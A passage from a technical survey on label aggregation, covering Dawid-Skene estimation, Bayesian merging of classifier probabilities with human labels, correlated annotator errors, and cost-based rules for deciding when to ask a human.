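$$\phi^{a}_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{x:\,h_a(x)=i} q_x(j)}{\sum_x q_x(j)} ,$$
with both sums over the inputs that $a$ labelled. Set the frequency $w_j$ of each class to the average of $q_x(j)$ over all inputs.
3. Recompute the class probabilities from the matrices, rescaling them to sum to 1:
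$$q_x(j) \propto w_j \prod_a \phi^{a}_{h_a(x),\,j} .$$
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose there are two equally common classes, cat and dog, and the current estimates are that three annotators label either class correctly with probabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The first annotator calls a photograph a cat and the other two call it a dog. The probability of these three answers is $0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.108$ if the photograph shows a cat and $0.1 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.042$ if it shows a dog, so cat gets a probability of $0.108 / (0.108 + 0.042) = 0.72$ although two of the three annotators chose dog. In the next round, the photograph counts as 0.72 of a cat that the first annotator got right and 0.28 of a dog that the first annotator got wrong.

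This procedure is an example of expectation-maximisation (EM). Each round makes the observed answers at least as probable as before, but the process can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall. Zhang and colleagues (2014) compute a more careful starting point that guarantees a good result given enough data, although the simple start did almost as well in practice. Majority voting had error rates of 10.31% to 34.86% on five real crowdsourcing datasets, and Dawid and Skene's method, started from the votes, had a lower error rate on all five. The error fell from 26.93% to 15.74% on web search results and from 19.58% to 16.66% on dog breeds. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a lead of six to seven points over majority voting with only three, five or seven votes per item. Those votes were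 simulated and independent, which is the best case for the method, and the lead was 3.0 to 3.5 points when the simulation left out deliberately misleading annotators.

Kerrigan and colleagues adapt the method to one annotator and one classifier, and keep the classifier's probabilities. Dawid and Skene's version would treat the classifier as a second annotator, keep only its top label and estimate a matrix for it. In Kerrigan and colleagues' version, the calibrated vector $\tilde m(x)$ replaces the class frequencies in step 3, and each round refits the temperature along with the annotator's matrix. A photograph then counts almost fully towards one class if the classifier is confident about it, and is otherwise split between classes. *BayesPath* (2026), a system for reading microscope slides of tissue, also uses a model's probabilities for each slide as both the prior and the starting point.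 Without any labels, it recovered the main confusions of its image reader, such as reading heart tissue as muscle.

### When answers alone are not enough

With two classes, two annotators are too few to estimate error rates from their answers alone. Their answers can form four patterns, whose frequencies provide three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns: the frequency of one class and two error rates per person. Three annotators provide seven numbers for seven unknowns. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) confirms that three are sufficient if their errors are independent given the true class and their answers are informative. Kerrigan and colleagues can use a single annotator only because they assume that the classifier's probabilities are right apart from the temperature. Even with many annotators, swapping the names "cat" and "dog" throughout the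 matrices and the guessed labels would explain the answers equally well. Starting from the majority vote normally leads to the correct naming, since most people are right more often than not.

The annotators also have to label some of the same items. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Ibrahim and Fu, 2021) estimates the matrices from how often each pair of annotators gives each pair of answers. With ten classes, this requires a table of 100 cells per pair, but two CIFAR-10H workers share only about four photographs. If the project controls who labels what, the paper suggests having a few designated annotators label items from other people's batches. The missing tables can then be calculated from the tables that include these annotators. CIFAR-10H doesn't really need this, because its roughly 51 labels per photograph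 usually leave little doubt about the class, so each worker's matrix can be estimated almost by counting their answers. A project with two or three labels per item can't rely on such counts.

More labels do not correct mistakes that annotators share. If every annotator labels the same blurred photographs of dogs as cats, the algorithm treats those labels as correct and overestimates everyone's accuracy on dogs. The clearest measurements of shared mistakes come from language models used as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which made them equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) lists 51 items on which all nine of its judges were wrong. Human annotators may share fewer mistakes than models with similar training, but the mistakes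 they do share inflate their estimated accuracy in the same way.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that annotators share. *VGGSounder* builds such a set into its algorithm. It keeps the classes of the trusted items fixed throughout and starts each annotator's matrix from that annotator's errors on those items. A few dozen trusted labels can help more here than thousands of extra votes, because only trusted labels can show that a unanimous answer is wrong.

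The method also assumes that every input has one true class. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) tested this on human ratings of whether material was safe. According to the fitted matrices, raters recognised safe items only 50% to 61% of the time, and the resulting labels moved away from the raw votes. The paper does not conclude that the raw votes were right. But where people honestly disagree, the algorithm has to count some of that disagreement as error, so it is a poor choice when the target is the consensus.

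### What ten labelled photographs can do

Kerrigan and colleagues measured how the error rate of the merged labels falls as the number of labelled photographs grows from ten into the thousands. They used 70% of the photographs for estimation and the rest for testing, with four networks on CIFAR-10H and, in the main comparison, one on each noise level of ImageNet-16H. With calibrated probabilities and priors on both estimates, as few as ten labelled photographs were enough for the merged labels to beat both the annotator and the classifier. The version without ground truth and the estimates without priors needed more human labels to achieve this. When they kept only the classifier's top label and discarded its probabilities, the merged labels never became useful on CIFAR-10H and became useful on ImageNet-16H only with many labelled photographs.

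Ten photographs over ten classes are one per class on average, so the confusion matrix is almost entirely the prior. The result therefore shows that a rough guess, with equal accuracy on every class, is good enough to combine a classifier with a typical CIFAR-10H worker. A system that chooses whom to ask also needs to know which of two annotators is better at a class such as dogs, and the result doesn't show that ten labels are enough to determine this. The curves also use randomly drawn crowd labels, although separate fits for individual workers gave similar results.

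The same paper gives a bound on how far estimation errors can carry over. Let $i$ be the annotator's answer and $y$ the true class. The merging formula needs the product of $\phi_{iy}$ and the true probability of $y$ given the classifier's output, but only has the estimates $\hat\phi_{iy}$ and $\tilde m_y(x)$. If the annotator's and the classifier's errors are conditionally independent, then on average

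$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\phi_{iy}\, P(y \mid m(x)) - \hat\phi_{iy}\, \tilde m_y(x)\bigr| \;\le\; \sum_{i,j} |\phi_{ij} - \hat\phi_{ij}| \;+\; \text{calibration error} ,$$

where the calibration error is the average gap between the calibrated probabilities and the true ones, taken class by class. The reason is that two products of numbers between 0 and 1 can differ by no more than the sum of the differences between their factors.

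The bound is very loose. For the worker with 20 labels per class and an accuracy of 0.90, the sum over a raw matrix averages about 2.1, while the left side can never exceed 1. If all ten classes are equally common, the sum can be divided by ten, which gives a more useful 0.21. Even then, the bound applies to the products before rescaling, not to the share of final labels that are wrong. It does separate the two sources of error. More labels will eventually shrink the matrix term to zero, but the calibration term stops falling once the single temperature is fitted as well as it can be. On CIFAR-10H that happened after about ten photographs, so any further labelling budget there should go towards estimating the annotators' matrices.

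## Combining the classifier's probabilities with human labels

### One annotator

Before anyone answers, the probability that input $x$ belongs to class $j$ is $m_j(x)$, which from here on means the calibrated probability. An annotator then answers $i$. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each class by the chance of that answer if the class were the true one:

$$P(y = j \mid h(x) = i,\, m(x)) \;\propto\; P(h(x) = i \mid y = j,\, m(x)) \; m_j(x) .$$

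The first factor could depend on the classifier's output, and estimating it in full would take a separate confusion matrix for every kind of output. Under conditional independence, the factor is just $\phi_{ij}$. Rescaling the products to sum to 1 gives the rule that Kerrigan and colleagues use:

$$P(y = j \mid h(x) = i,\, m(x)) = \frac{\phi_{ij}\, m_j(x)}{\sum_k \phi_{ik}\, m_k(x)} .$$

In the running example, the annotator looks at the photograph and answers "dog":

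| Class | Classifier | Chance of the answer "dog" | Product | Merged probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.060 | 0.17 |
| dog | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.280 | 0.81 |
| deer | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The merged label is dog, with a 19% chance of being wrong.

Odds are often easier to work with. This annotator answers "dog" eight times as often on dogs as on cats, so the answer multiplies dog's odds against cat by eight, from 0.58 to 4.7. If the classifier's odds for cat against dog had been more than eight to one, the label would have stayed "cat". The answer "deer" would not have changed the label either, because it only raises deer's odds against cat from 1/12 to 2/3. Cat would remain the most probable class at 0.44, whereas deferring to the annotator would have made "deer" the final label.

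For the annotator who calls every doubtful animal a cat, the factor that multiplies the odds depends on the answer. If cat and dog are the only classes, an answer of "dog" multiplies the odds of dog by $0.70/0.03 \approx 23$, while an answer of "cat" multiplies the odds of cat by only $0.97/0.30 \approx 3$.

Kerrigan and colleagues apply the rule to a noisy picture of a bear. The person labeled it a dog, and the classifier gave bear a calibrated probability of 0.78. The combined probability of bear was 0.74, so the person's mistake lowered it only slightly.

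### Several annotators

Singh and colleagues extend the rule to several annotators by multiplying in one matrix entry per answer. If annotator $a$ in group $S$ answers $h_a(x)$, then

$$P(y = j \mid \text{all answers},\, m(x)) \;\propto\; m_j(x) \prod_{a \in S} \phi^{a}_{h_a(x),\,j} .$$

The calculation uses the classifier's probability only once, however many people answer. The order of the answers makes no difference, so a system can also apply the one-annotator rule repeatedly, using each merged result as the starting point for the next answer. If a second, equally good annotator also calls the photograph in the running example a dog, the probability of dog rises from 0.81 to 0.97. If the second annotator says "cat" instead, the odds of cat to dog return to the classifier's original 0.60 to 0.35, and only deer becomes less likely.

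The one-annotator rule assumes that the annotator's answer is independent of the classifier, given the true class. The product also assumes that the annotators' answers are independent of each other, given the true class.

Singh and colleagues also tried first reducing the answers to a single label, for example by taking the most accurate person who voted with the majority, and then applying the one-annotator rule. That loses the size of the majority. But they report on their project page, *Combining Human AI Predictions*, that merging everybody's labels can give poor accuracy too, which is why they count only some of the answers. If the matrices were exact and the answers independent, an extra answer could never raise the average error rate. A loss of accuracy must therefore come from bad estimates or from dependence, and both get worse as the group grows, because the product multiplies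 the mistakes in all the matrices together.

### What makes the merged label right

How much an annotator helps depends on how confident the classifier is, as well as on how often each of them is right. Kerrigan and colleagues express this with the odds that each source puts on the true class $y$. When the annotator answers $i$, these are

$$r_m = \frac{m_y(x)}{1 - m_y(x)} , \qquad r_h = \frac{\phi_{iy}}{1 - \phi_{iy}} .$$

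The accuracy of the merged labels has a proven lower bound of $P(r_m \ge 1/r_h)$, the probability that the classifier's odds are at least the inverse of the annotator's odds.

For the annotator in the running example, a correct answer has $\phi_{iy} = 0.80$ and odds of 4. The merged label is then right if the classifier's odds on the true class exceed 1/4, a probability above 0.20. A wrong answer has $\phi_{iy} = 0.10$ and odds of 1/9, so the merged label is guaranteed to be right only if the classifier gives the true class a probability above 0.90. A correct answer can therefore correct the classifier's label on photographs where it gave the true class only 0.30, and a wrong answer can make the merged label wrong on some where it gave the true class 0.70.

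An overconfident classifier gets too much weight relative to the annotator, and an underconfident one gets too little. For example, when an overconfident classifier is wrong, it may give the true class a probability of 0.10 instead of 0.30, so a correct annotator can no longer fix the photograph's label. An underconfident classifier may give the true class 0.80 instead of 0.95, so a wrong answer can overrule it. Kerrigan and colleagues tested this by changing the temperature of ResNet-164 on CIFAR-10H. The combined error rate approached the classifier's own at very low temperatures, because no answer could change the label, and the annotator's at very high temperatures. The calibrated version did better than either extreme, and the pattern was the same on ImageNet-16H.

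The theorem needs a condition that Kerrigan and colleagues don't state. Their proof assumes that $1 - \phi_{iy}$ is at least as large as every other entry in row $i$ of the matrix. This holds in the running example because the rows happen to sum to 1, but only the columns have to, and a biased annotator can violate the condition. Suppose 80% of the photographs in a collection show dogs, the classifier gives dog 0.8 and cat 0.2 on every photograph, and its output is combined with the labels of the annotator who answers "cat" on 97% of cats and 30% of dogs. The merged label is always dog, so it is right 80% of the time, but the theorem would give a lower bound of 99.4%.

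A version that always holds compares the true class with its strongest rival in each source. The merged label is right whenever

$$\frac{m_y(x)}{\max_{k \ne y} m_k(x)} \cdot \frac{\phi_{iy}}{\max_{k \ne y} \phi_{ik}} > 1 ,$$

and the same proof establishes this. The extension by Singh and colleagues, which replaces $r_h$ with the product of all the annotators' odds, needs the extra condition too.

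### The error rates in 2021

On CIFAR-10H, ResNet-164 misclassified 6.10% of photographs, and a randomly drawn human label was wrong on 4.62%. Combining the network's probabilities with the human label reduced the error rate to 2.85%. On ImageNet-16H at the lowest noise level, VGG-19 erred on 11.1% of images, people on 9.99%, and the two combined on 6.62%. Both were ordinary image networks of the time, and the gain was smaller with a better one. DenseNet, the most accurate of the four networks tested on CIFAR-10H, had an error rate of 3.25% alone and 2.01% when combined with a human label.

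On CIFAR-10H, the gain from merging depends on using the classifier's probabilities. Merging only ResNet-164's top label with the person's, using a confusion matrix for each, gave an error rate of 4.71%, no better than the person alone. Calibration mattered less there. In one set of runs, temperature scaling lowered the merged error rate from 3.05% to 2.78%. On ImageNet-16H at the lowest noise level, merging the two labels alone gave an error rate of 6.78%, lower than either the person's or the classifier's. Merging with the classifier's probabilities gave 7.52% when they were uncalibrated and 6.03% when they were calibrated.

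That set of runs also covers all four noise levels. The last column below shows dependence as conditional mutual information, the number of bits of information one source's label gives about the other's once the true class is known. It is zero if the labels are conditionally independent.

| Images and classifier | Person's error | Classifier's error | Merged error | Dependence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
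| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-164 | 4.62% | 6.10% | 2.78% | 0.038 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 80, VGG-19 | 9.99% | 11.10% | 6.03% | 0.119 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 95, VGG-19 | 14.07% | 12.58% | 7.89% | 0.174 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 110, VGG-19 | 22.99% | 15.51% | 11.62% | 0.230 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 125, VGG-19 | 39.76% | 22.07% | 19.63% | 0.314 |

Merging removes 40% of the better source's errors at the lowest noise level but only 11% at the highest. Dependence between the sources rises over the same range, but people also become much less accurate than the classifier, so we can't use the table to separate the two causes.

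### When mistakes are shared

Kerrigan and colleagues conclude that dependence between human and classifier labels is close to zero on CIFAR-10H and weak on ImageNet-16H. The CIFAR-10H conclusion is a little too strong. When the person and the classifier are both nearly always right, their labels can share little information, so a low measure of dependence doesn't rule out shared mistakes. In one of the paper's splits, the person was wrong on 4.70% of photographs and ResNet-164 on 6.40%. If those errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.30% of photographs, but both were wrong on 1.03%. Some of the excess may come from classes that are hard for everybody, such as cats, which would be consistent with conditional independence.

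An example with two classes shows what dependence does to the probabilities. The classifier gives the first class 0.70 and the second 0.30, and every annotator is right 75% of the time on both classes. One vote for the second class raises it to

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.75}{0.30 \times 0.75 + 0.70 \times 0.25} \approx 0.56 .$$

If one person's vote brings the probability that a label is correct to 0.56, a second, independent vote for the same label might raise it to 0.79. But if the second person copies the first, the second vote adds no information and the probability should stay at 0.56. The product rule gives 0.79 in both cases, so with a copied vote it puts the chance of an error at 21% instead of 44%. A system that relies on this figure will stop buying labels too early.

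Partial copying is nearly as bad as full copying. If the second person copies the first person's answer half the time and otherwise judges independently, the correct probability is 0.64, much closer to the probability from one vote than to that from two independent votes.

The final label doesn't change in this example, since the second class wins either way. Kerrigan and colleagues point out that a rule based on independence can still choose the best label when the assumption is false. But it can also choose the wrong one. If the classifier had started at 0.80 and 0.20, one vote would have left the first class ahead at 0.57, and counting a copied second vote as independent would have wrongly put the second class ahead at 0.69. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a similar case with three language models, two of which share training data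 and prompts. Even when each model's error rates are exactly right, assuming independence produces the opposite label from the correct calculation.

### Looking at the same picture

The rule can count evidence twice even when the annotator copies no one. Suppose a classifier has extracted all the information in a blurred photograph, and 60% of the photographs that look like it show cats and 40% show dogs. A person who sees the same blur can't know more than that, so the answer "dog" shouldn't change the probabilities. With the matrix from the running example, the rule would raise the probability of dog from 0.4 to 0.84. The matrix averages over all photographs, including clear ones on which the annotator is reliable, so it overstates how informative an answer is on a blurred one.

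In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove that if the classifier's probabilities are already the best possible for the picture, and the annotator sees only the picture, merging in an informative annotator's answers makes the probabilities worse. They also varied the temperature of VGG-19 on ImageNet-16H at the lowest noise level. The best-calibrated version never produced the best merged predictions on accuracy, calibration error or log loss. They report similar results on CIFAR-10H, using human answers they had made less certain.

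This result and that of the earlier temperature experiment can both hold, though they seem to conflict. Kerrigan and colleagues compared a calibrated classifier with badly miscalibrated ones, and the best temperature may be close to the calibrated one but not equal to it.

The problem disappeared when the annotator and the classifier had different information. Nalisnick and colleagues used HAM10000, a dataset of skin lesion photographs, and simulated the human with other programs. When the simulated human had only the patient's age, sex and the site of the lesion, the best-calibrated image classifier gave the best merged predictions. When the simulated human had the same image as the classifier, the worst-calibrated classifier gave the best merged accuracy. The independence assumption therefore probably suits a doctor who has examined the patient better than one who sees only the scan. CIFAR-10H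 is a fairly hard test of the assumption because people and classifiers look at the same 32-by-32 pixels.

Double counting may also explain why, at the highest noise level in the 2021 results, the merged probabilities had a calibration error of 8.46%, worse than the classifier's own 7.29%. Fitting a second temperature to the merged probabilities cut the error to 4.49%. This gives the system a better estimate of the chance that the merged label is wrong, which it needs to decide whether to buy another answer.

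### Two classifiers, two people, or one of each

Errors are most dependent between sources of the same kind. Kerrigan and colleagues took the top label from one network, treated it as a person's answer, and merged it with another network's probabilities. In all twelve pairings on CIFAR-10H, the result was worse than the better network alone. Adding labels from PreResNet-164, which was wrong on 5.17% of photographs, raised DenseNet's error rate from 3.20% to 3.93%. Adding a person's labels, which were wrong on 4.57%, lowered it from 3.20% to 2.10%. The two networks were both wrong on 2.07% of photographs, whereas DenseNet and the person were both wrong on only 0.60%. On ImageNet-16H, merging two networks did improve accuracy for a few pairs, by at most 0.2 percentage points.

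*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which each person or classifier has a hidden score for every class, and the scores of any two can be correlated. On ImageNet-16H, the paper estimates a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers, and about 0.7 between two people.

The last number is a problem for the product rule. If two equally good sources have correlation $\rho$, averaging their scores improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{2/(1+\rho)}$. That is a gain of 41% for independent sources, 20% at a correlation of 0.4, and only 8% at 0.7. The first human label therefore adds a good deal to the classifier, but the second adds much less than the product rule implies. The correlations are between hidden scores on distorted pictures, so the figures may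 not carry over to other tasks.

### Allowing for dependence

*Tell Me Why* (2025) derives a simple correction. If $t$ experts have signals that follow a normal distribution and are all equally correlated, the right calculation adds up their evidence, measured in log-odds, and multiplies each contribution by

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + (t-1)\rho} .$$

For the product rule, this means raising each annotator's matrix entries to the power $w$. The correction is only approximate because votes are not normally distributed signals, but it gives sensible results in the two-class example. With $\rho = 1$, two votes count as one and the answer is 0.56. With $\rho = 0.5$, the answer is 0.65, close to the 0.64 for partial copying. The total weight cannot exceed $1/\rho$, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a hundred annotators carry no more weight than two independent ones.

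Fuller models estimate the dependence from data. The hidden-score model of Steyvers and colleagues can also use people's ratings of their own confidence as low, medium or high. Trick and Rothkopf (2021), in *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation*, model sources that each give a probability for every class. They find that merging should reduce uncertainty less as the correlation rises, and not at all when it reaches 1. For sources that give only labels, they point to an earlier model by Kim and Ghahramani. Kelly and colleagues model the correlations among a classifier and a pool of experts to predict votes the experts have not yet cast.

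All of these models need inputs that the same sources have labelled. In CIFAR-10H, any two workers labelled so few of the same photographs that it is more realistic to estimate one correlation for the whole pool than one for each pair. Steyvers and colleagues likewise use one set of parameters for all their participants, because each person labelled few images.

### Hiding the classifier's answer

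One source of dependence is easy to prevent by having annotators answer before they see the classifier's prediction or each other's answers. In the running example, an annotator who sees "cat, 60%" and just agrees adds no information, but the rule still raises the probability of cat to 0.92. The confusion matrix would also be wrong if it was estimated from people who worked without seeing the prediction.

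Asking people to combine the two sources in their heads is risky. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats a program's advice as independent of what they already know, a habit that earlier experiments have found in other settings. When much of the program's information overlaps with the person's own, the person counts the shared information twice, and in the model weak advice can then make decisions worse than no advice at all.

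Some workplaces can't hide the classifier's prediction from annotators, for instance because it is already on the radiologist's screen. The first factor in Bayes' rule, the probability of the annotator's answer given the true class, then has to depend on the displayed prediction too. A workable approximation is to estimate a separate confusion matrix for each class the classifier might display, using answers given when that class was shown. With ten classes, each annotator needs ten matrices, and estimating them takes ten times as many answers.

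## Deciding whether to ask anyone

Once the system can merge an answer with the classifier's probabilities, it can estimate the answer's value before paying for it. The full calculation needs the whole probability vector and the annotator's confusion matrix, but many systems use rules that need less information. The simplest rule needs only the classifier's largest probability for the input, $m_{\max}(x)$. A more careful rule also needs the annotator's chance of being right on that input. This section assumes that only one annotator is available, each label costs $c$, and each error costs $C$.

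### A threshold on the classifier's probability

If the classifier labels the input alone, the expected cost is $C(1 - m_{\max}(x))$. If the annotator were always right, asking would cost $c$ and nothing more. The system should then ask when

$$m_{\max}(x) < 1 - \frac{c}{C} .$$

This is Chow's rule, with the label cost as the penalty for withholding an answer. In the running example, an error costs ten times as much as a label, so the threshold is 0.90, and the photograph with a probability of 0.60 for cat goes to the annotator. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule for any number of classes and lets the penalty vary from input to input. The error cost can vary too, as it does for the fraud alerts in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. If a mistake about one payment costs 1,000 times as much as a label, the threshold for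 that payment is 0.999.

The system only has to determine whether the probability is above or below the threshold. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a penalty of 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.8, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Calibration errors therefore do the most harm near the threshold.

Real annotators make mistakes, which lowers the threshold. If the annotator errs at the same rate $e$ on every input and the annotator's answer is final, asking costs $c + Ce$, and the threshold becomes $1 - e - c/C$. The annotator in the running example is right 80% of the time, so the threshold is 0.70. With a threshold of 0.90, a photograph with a top probability of 0.80 would go to the annotator at an expected cost of 1 + 2 = 3, even though the classifier's own answer has an expected cost of only 2.

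Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that a confidence threshold is enough to decide when to ask for help if the helper has the same error rate on every input. They study a small classifier that can pass inputs to a larger one, but the argument also covers a human helper. The threshold also gives the best possible trade-off between errors and requests for help under a weaker condition, which is that ranking inputs by the classifier's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by how far that chance exceeds the helper's.

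### Comparing the classifier with the annotator

The two orders often disagree because people find some inputs harder than others. Let $a(x)$ be the annotator's chance of being right on input $x$. Deferral costs $c + C(1 - a(x))$, so it is cheaper than using the classifier's answer when

$$a(x) - m_{\max}(x) > \frac{c}{C} .$$

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that no deferral rule does better, provided both probabilities are correct. In the running example, the difference is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, which exceeds 0.10, so deferring lowers the expected cost from 4 to 3.

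They also tested how much a threshold loses when the helper is a specialist. They trained a small classifier on all of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a larger one on all of its dog photographs but only a fraction of the others. When that fraction was 100%, the threshold did about as well as a rule that also used the larger model's confidence. At 4% and 2% it did clearly worse, because it still sent the dog specialist photographs of other things whenever the small classifier was unsure, and the specialist was bad at those. A small network trained to predict which model would be right avoided much of this loss without consulting the specialist first.

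The system can again use the estimate $a(x) \approx \sum_j \phi_{jj}\, m_j(x)$ for a human annotator, but the estimate can go out of date within hours. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning.

Deferral is worth paying for only if the classifier has missed something in the picture or the annotator knows something else, such as the patient's history. Suppose instead that the classifier's probabilities are the best anyone could derive from the picture, and the annotator sees only the picture. Then whatever class $j$ the annotator names is right with probability $m_j(x)$, which can't exceed $m_{\max}(x)$, so the annotator can't be more accurate than the classifier.

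But if the annotator has extra information, the system can't identify the cases where it is useful. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this leaves an error no deferral rule can remove. Suppose a classifier gives its top diagnosis a probability of 0.75 on a certain kind of scan. The patient's history is informative in half of these cases. A doctor is right 95% of the time when it is and 65% of the time when it isn't. The system has only the scan, so it uses the doctor's average accuracy of 80% and, if labels are free, defers every such case. If it could identify the informative histories, it could defer only those cases and be right 85% of the time.

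### The expected value of a label

If the system will merge the answer instead of deferring, it should base the decision to ask on the accuracy of the merged label. Suppose the annotator would answer $i$. The merged probability of class $j$ is then $\phi_{ij}\, m_j(x)$ divided by the probability of hearing $i$. The system picks the class with the largest value. To get the expected accuracy, weight each of these largest values by the probability of the answer it follows. The division cancels, leaving

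$$A(x) = \sum_i \max_j \, \phi_{ij}\, m_j(x) .$$

The net value of buying the label is

$$C\,\bigl(A(x) - m_{\max}(x)\bigr) - c ,$$

and the system should ask when this is positive. Decision theorists call the first term the value of information, which Amin and colleagues define as the reduction in expected loss when someone uses a signal optimally.

For the running example, the products are:

| Answer | Cat | Dog | Deer | Merged label | Probability of that answer and a correct merged label |
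|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.480 | 0.035 | 0.005 | cat | 0.48 |
| dog | 0.060 | 0.280 | 0.005 | dog | 0.28 |
| deer | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.040 | cat | 0.06 |

The last column sums to 0.82, the probability that combination is right. The classifier alone is right with probability 0.60, so the label is worth 10 × 0.22 = 2.2, or 1.2 after paying for it. Deferral would be right with probability 0.48 + 0.28 + 0.04 = 0.80. The two methods differ only when the annotator answers "deer". Combination predicts cat instead, which gains 0.060 − 0.040 = 0.02. If the system would follow the annotator whatever the answer, deferral and combination are equally accurate.

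Mallela and colleagues reject deferral when people make mistakes and are expensive to ask. In this example, choosing between deferral and combination matters much less than deciding whether to ask at all. The expected cost is 4.0 for the classifier alone, 3.0 with deferral and 2.8 with combination.

### When a label is worth nothing

A label can only help if some answer would change the decision. To see this, let $t$ be the classifier's top class. The entries in column $t$ of the confusion matrix sum to 1, so $m_t(x) = \sum_i \phi_{it}\, m_t(x)$, and the gain in accuracy is

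$$A(x) - m_t(x) = \sum_i \Bigl( \max_j \phi_{ij}\, m_j(x) - \phi_{it}\, m_t(x) \Bigr) .$$

Every term is zero or more, and a term is zero whenever the system would keep its original label after answer $i$. The gain is therefore positive exactly when, for some answer $i$ and some class $j$,

$$\frac{\phi_{ij}}{\phi_{it}} > \frac{m_t(x)}{m_j(x)} .$$

An answer changes the label only if it favours the rival class more strongly than the classifier favours its own. In the running example, only "dog" does. It corrects the label with probability 0.28 and makes a correct label wrong with probability 0.06, so the gain is 0.22.

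One answer from this annotator multiplies the odds by at most eight, so a single label is worthless, even if free, once the top class has a probability above 8/9. Two labels might still be worth buying, since two answers of "dog" would multiply the odds by 64.

The following four photographs show how the rules differ. The prices and the annotator are the same as before, so a gain in accuracy has to exceed 0.10 to justify a label.

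| Cat, dog, deer | Chow's threshold of 0.90 | Gain from deferral | Gain from combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | ask | 0.20: ask | 0.22: ask |
| 0.72, 0.25, 0.03 | ask | 0.08: don't ask | 0.128: ask |
| 0.72, 0.14, 0.14 | ask | 0.08: don't ask | 0.08: don't ask |
| 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | ask | −0.05: don't ask | 0: don't ask |

The two middle photographs have the same top probability, so a threshold on that probability can't treat them differently. But a label is worth buying only for the one with nearly all the remaining probability on dog, because the system can ignore an unlikely answer of "deer" and benefit from "dog". For the other, the remaining probability is split evenly, so the system has to follow the annotator every time and gains nothing from merging.

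### Miscalibrated probabilities

All of these calculations treat $m(x)$ as correct. Before temperature scaling, the classifier in the running example gave cat 0.742, dog 0.253 and deer 0.005. With those numbers, deferral seems to gain only 0.058, so the system would not defer and would miss an expected saving of 1. Combination seems to gain 0.128, so the system would still buy the label but would estimate its net value at about 0.3 instead of 1.2.

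Calibration matters less if a manager fixes the share of inputs to ask about instead of setting prices. The system then only has to rank the inputs by uncertainty, and temperature scaling hardly changes that ranking, or doesn't change it at all when there are only two classes.

For the same reason, temperature scaling does little about confident errors. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real classifiers with an ideal that ranks every correct prediction above every wrong one. With that ranking, a classifier with 12% errors could label 88% of inputs on its own without a mistake. Real classifiers fall short, partly because some inputs are ambiguous and partly because the classifier assigns high confidence to some wrong answers. In the paper's experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but not the ranking. Scores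 that drew on more of the network's internal features, or on several models, ranked the inputs better.

Some confident errors cost less to accept than to prevent. Suppose each error costs 10 and each annotator's answer costs 1. Among 100 photographs with a correctly calibrated top probability of 0.97, about three labels are wrong, which costs 30, while asking about all 100 would cost 100. But if the classifier gives 100 photographs a probability of 0.97 and is right on only 80% of them, its errors cost 200. Asking an annotator who is right on 95% would reduce the total cost to 150, but none of the rules would send the photographs to anyone. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, cites an argument by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri that confidence thresholds are generally suboptimal unless the classifier is already the best possible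 one.

Inputs unlike anything in the training data are a common source of such errors. A classifier may give a high probability to some class for a photograph from a broken camera, or to "dog" for a photograph of a fox. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates rejection for novelty from rejection for ambiguity, where the classes overlap or the model is too simple, as does *Classification with Reject Option* (2025). The rules above deal only with ambiguity. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate filter that can catch novel inputs before they reach the classifier. The system should send those inputs to a person whatever the formula gives, because the annotator's confusion matrix doesn't include unknown classes such as "fox" either.

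### Inputs that are hard for people too

Jitkrittum and colleagues simulated inputs that are hard for everyone by giving random labels to the CIFAR-100 training images of 10 or 25 classes. The small network had low confidence on those classes, so a confidence threshold sent their images to a larger network, which was trained on the same random labels and did no better.

The expected-value formula can lead to the same mistake, even though it uses the confusion matrix. For the blurred photographs in the earlier example, 60% cats and 40% dogs, it predicts a gain of 0.26, so the label would be worth 2.6. The label's real value is negative if the annotator says "dog" on half of these photographs regardless of the animal, because the merged labels are then right only 50% of the time, compared with 60% for the classifier alone. The system pays 1 for the label and loses another 1 through extra errors.

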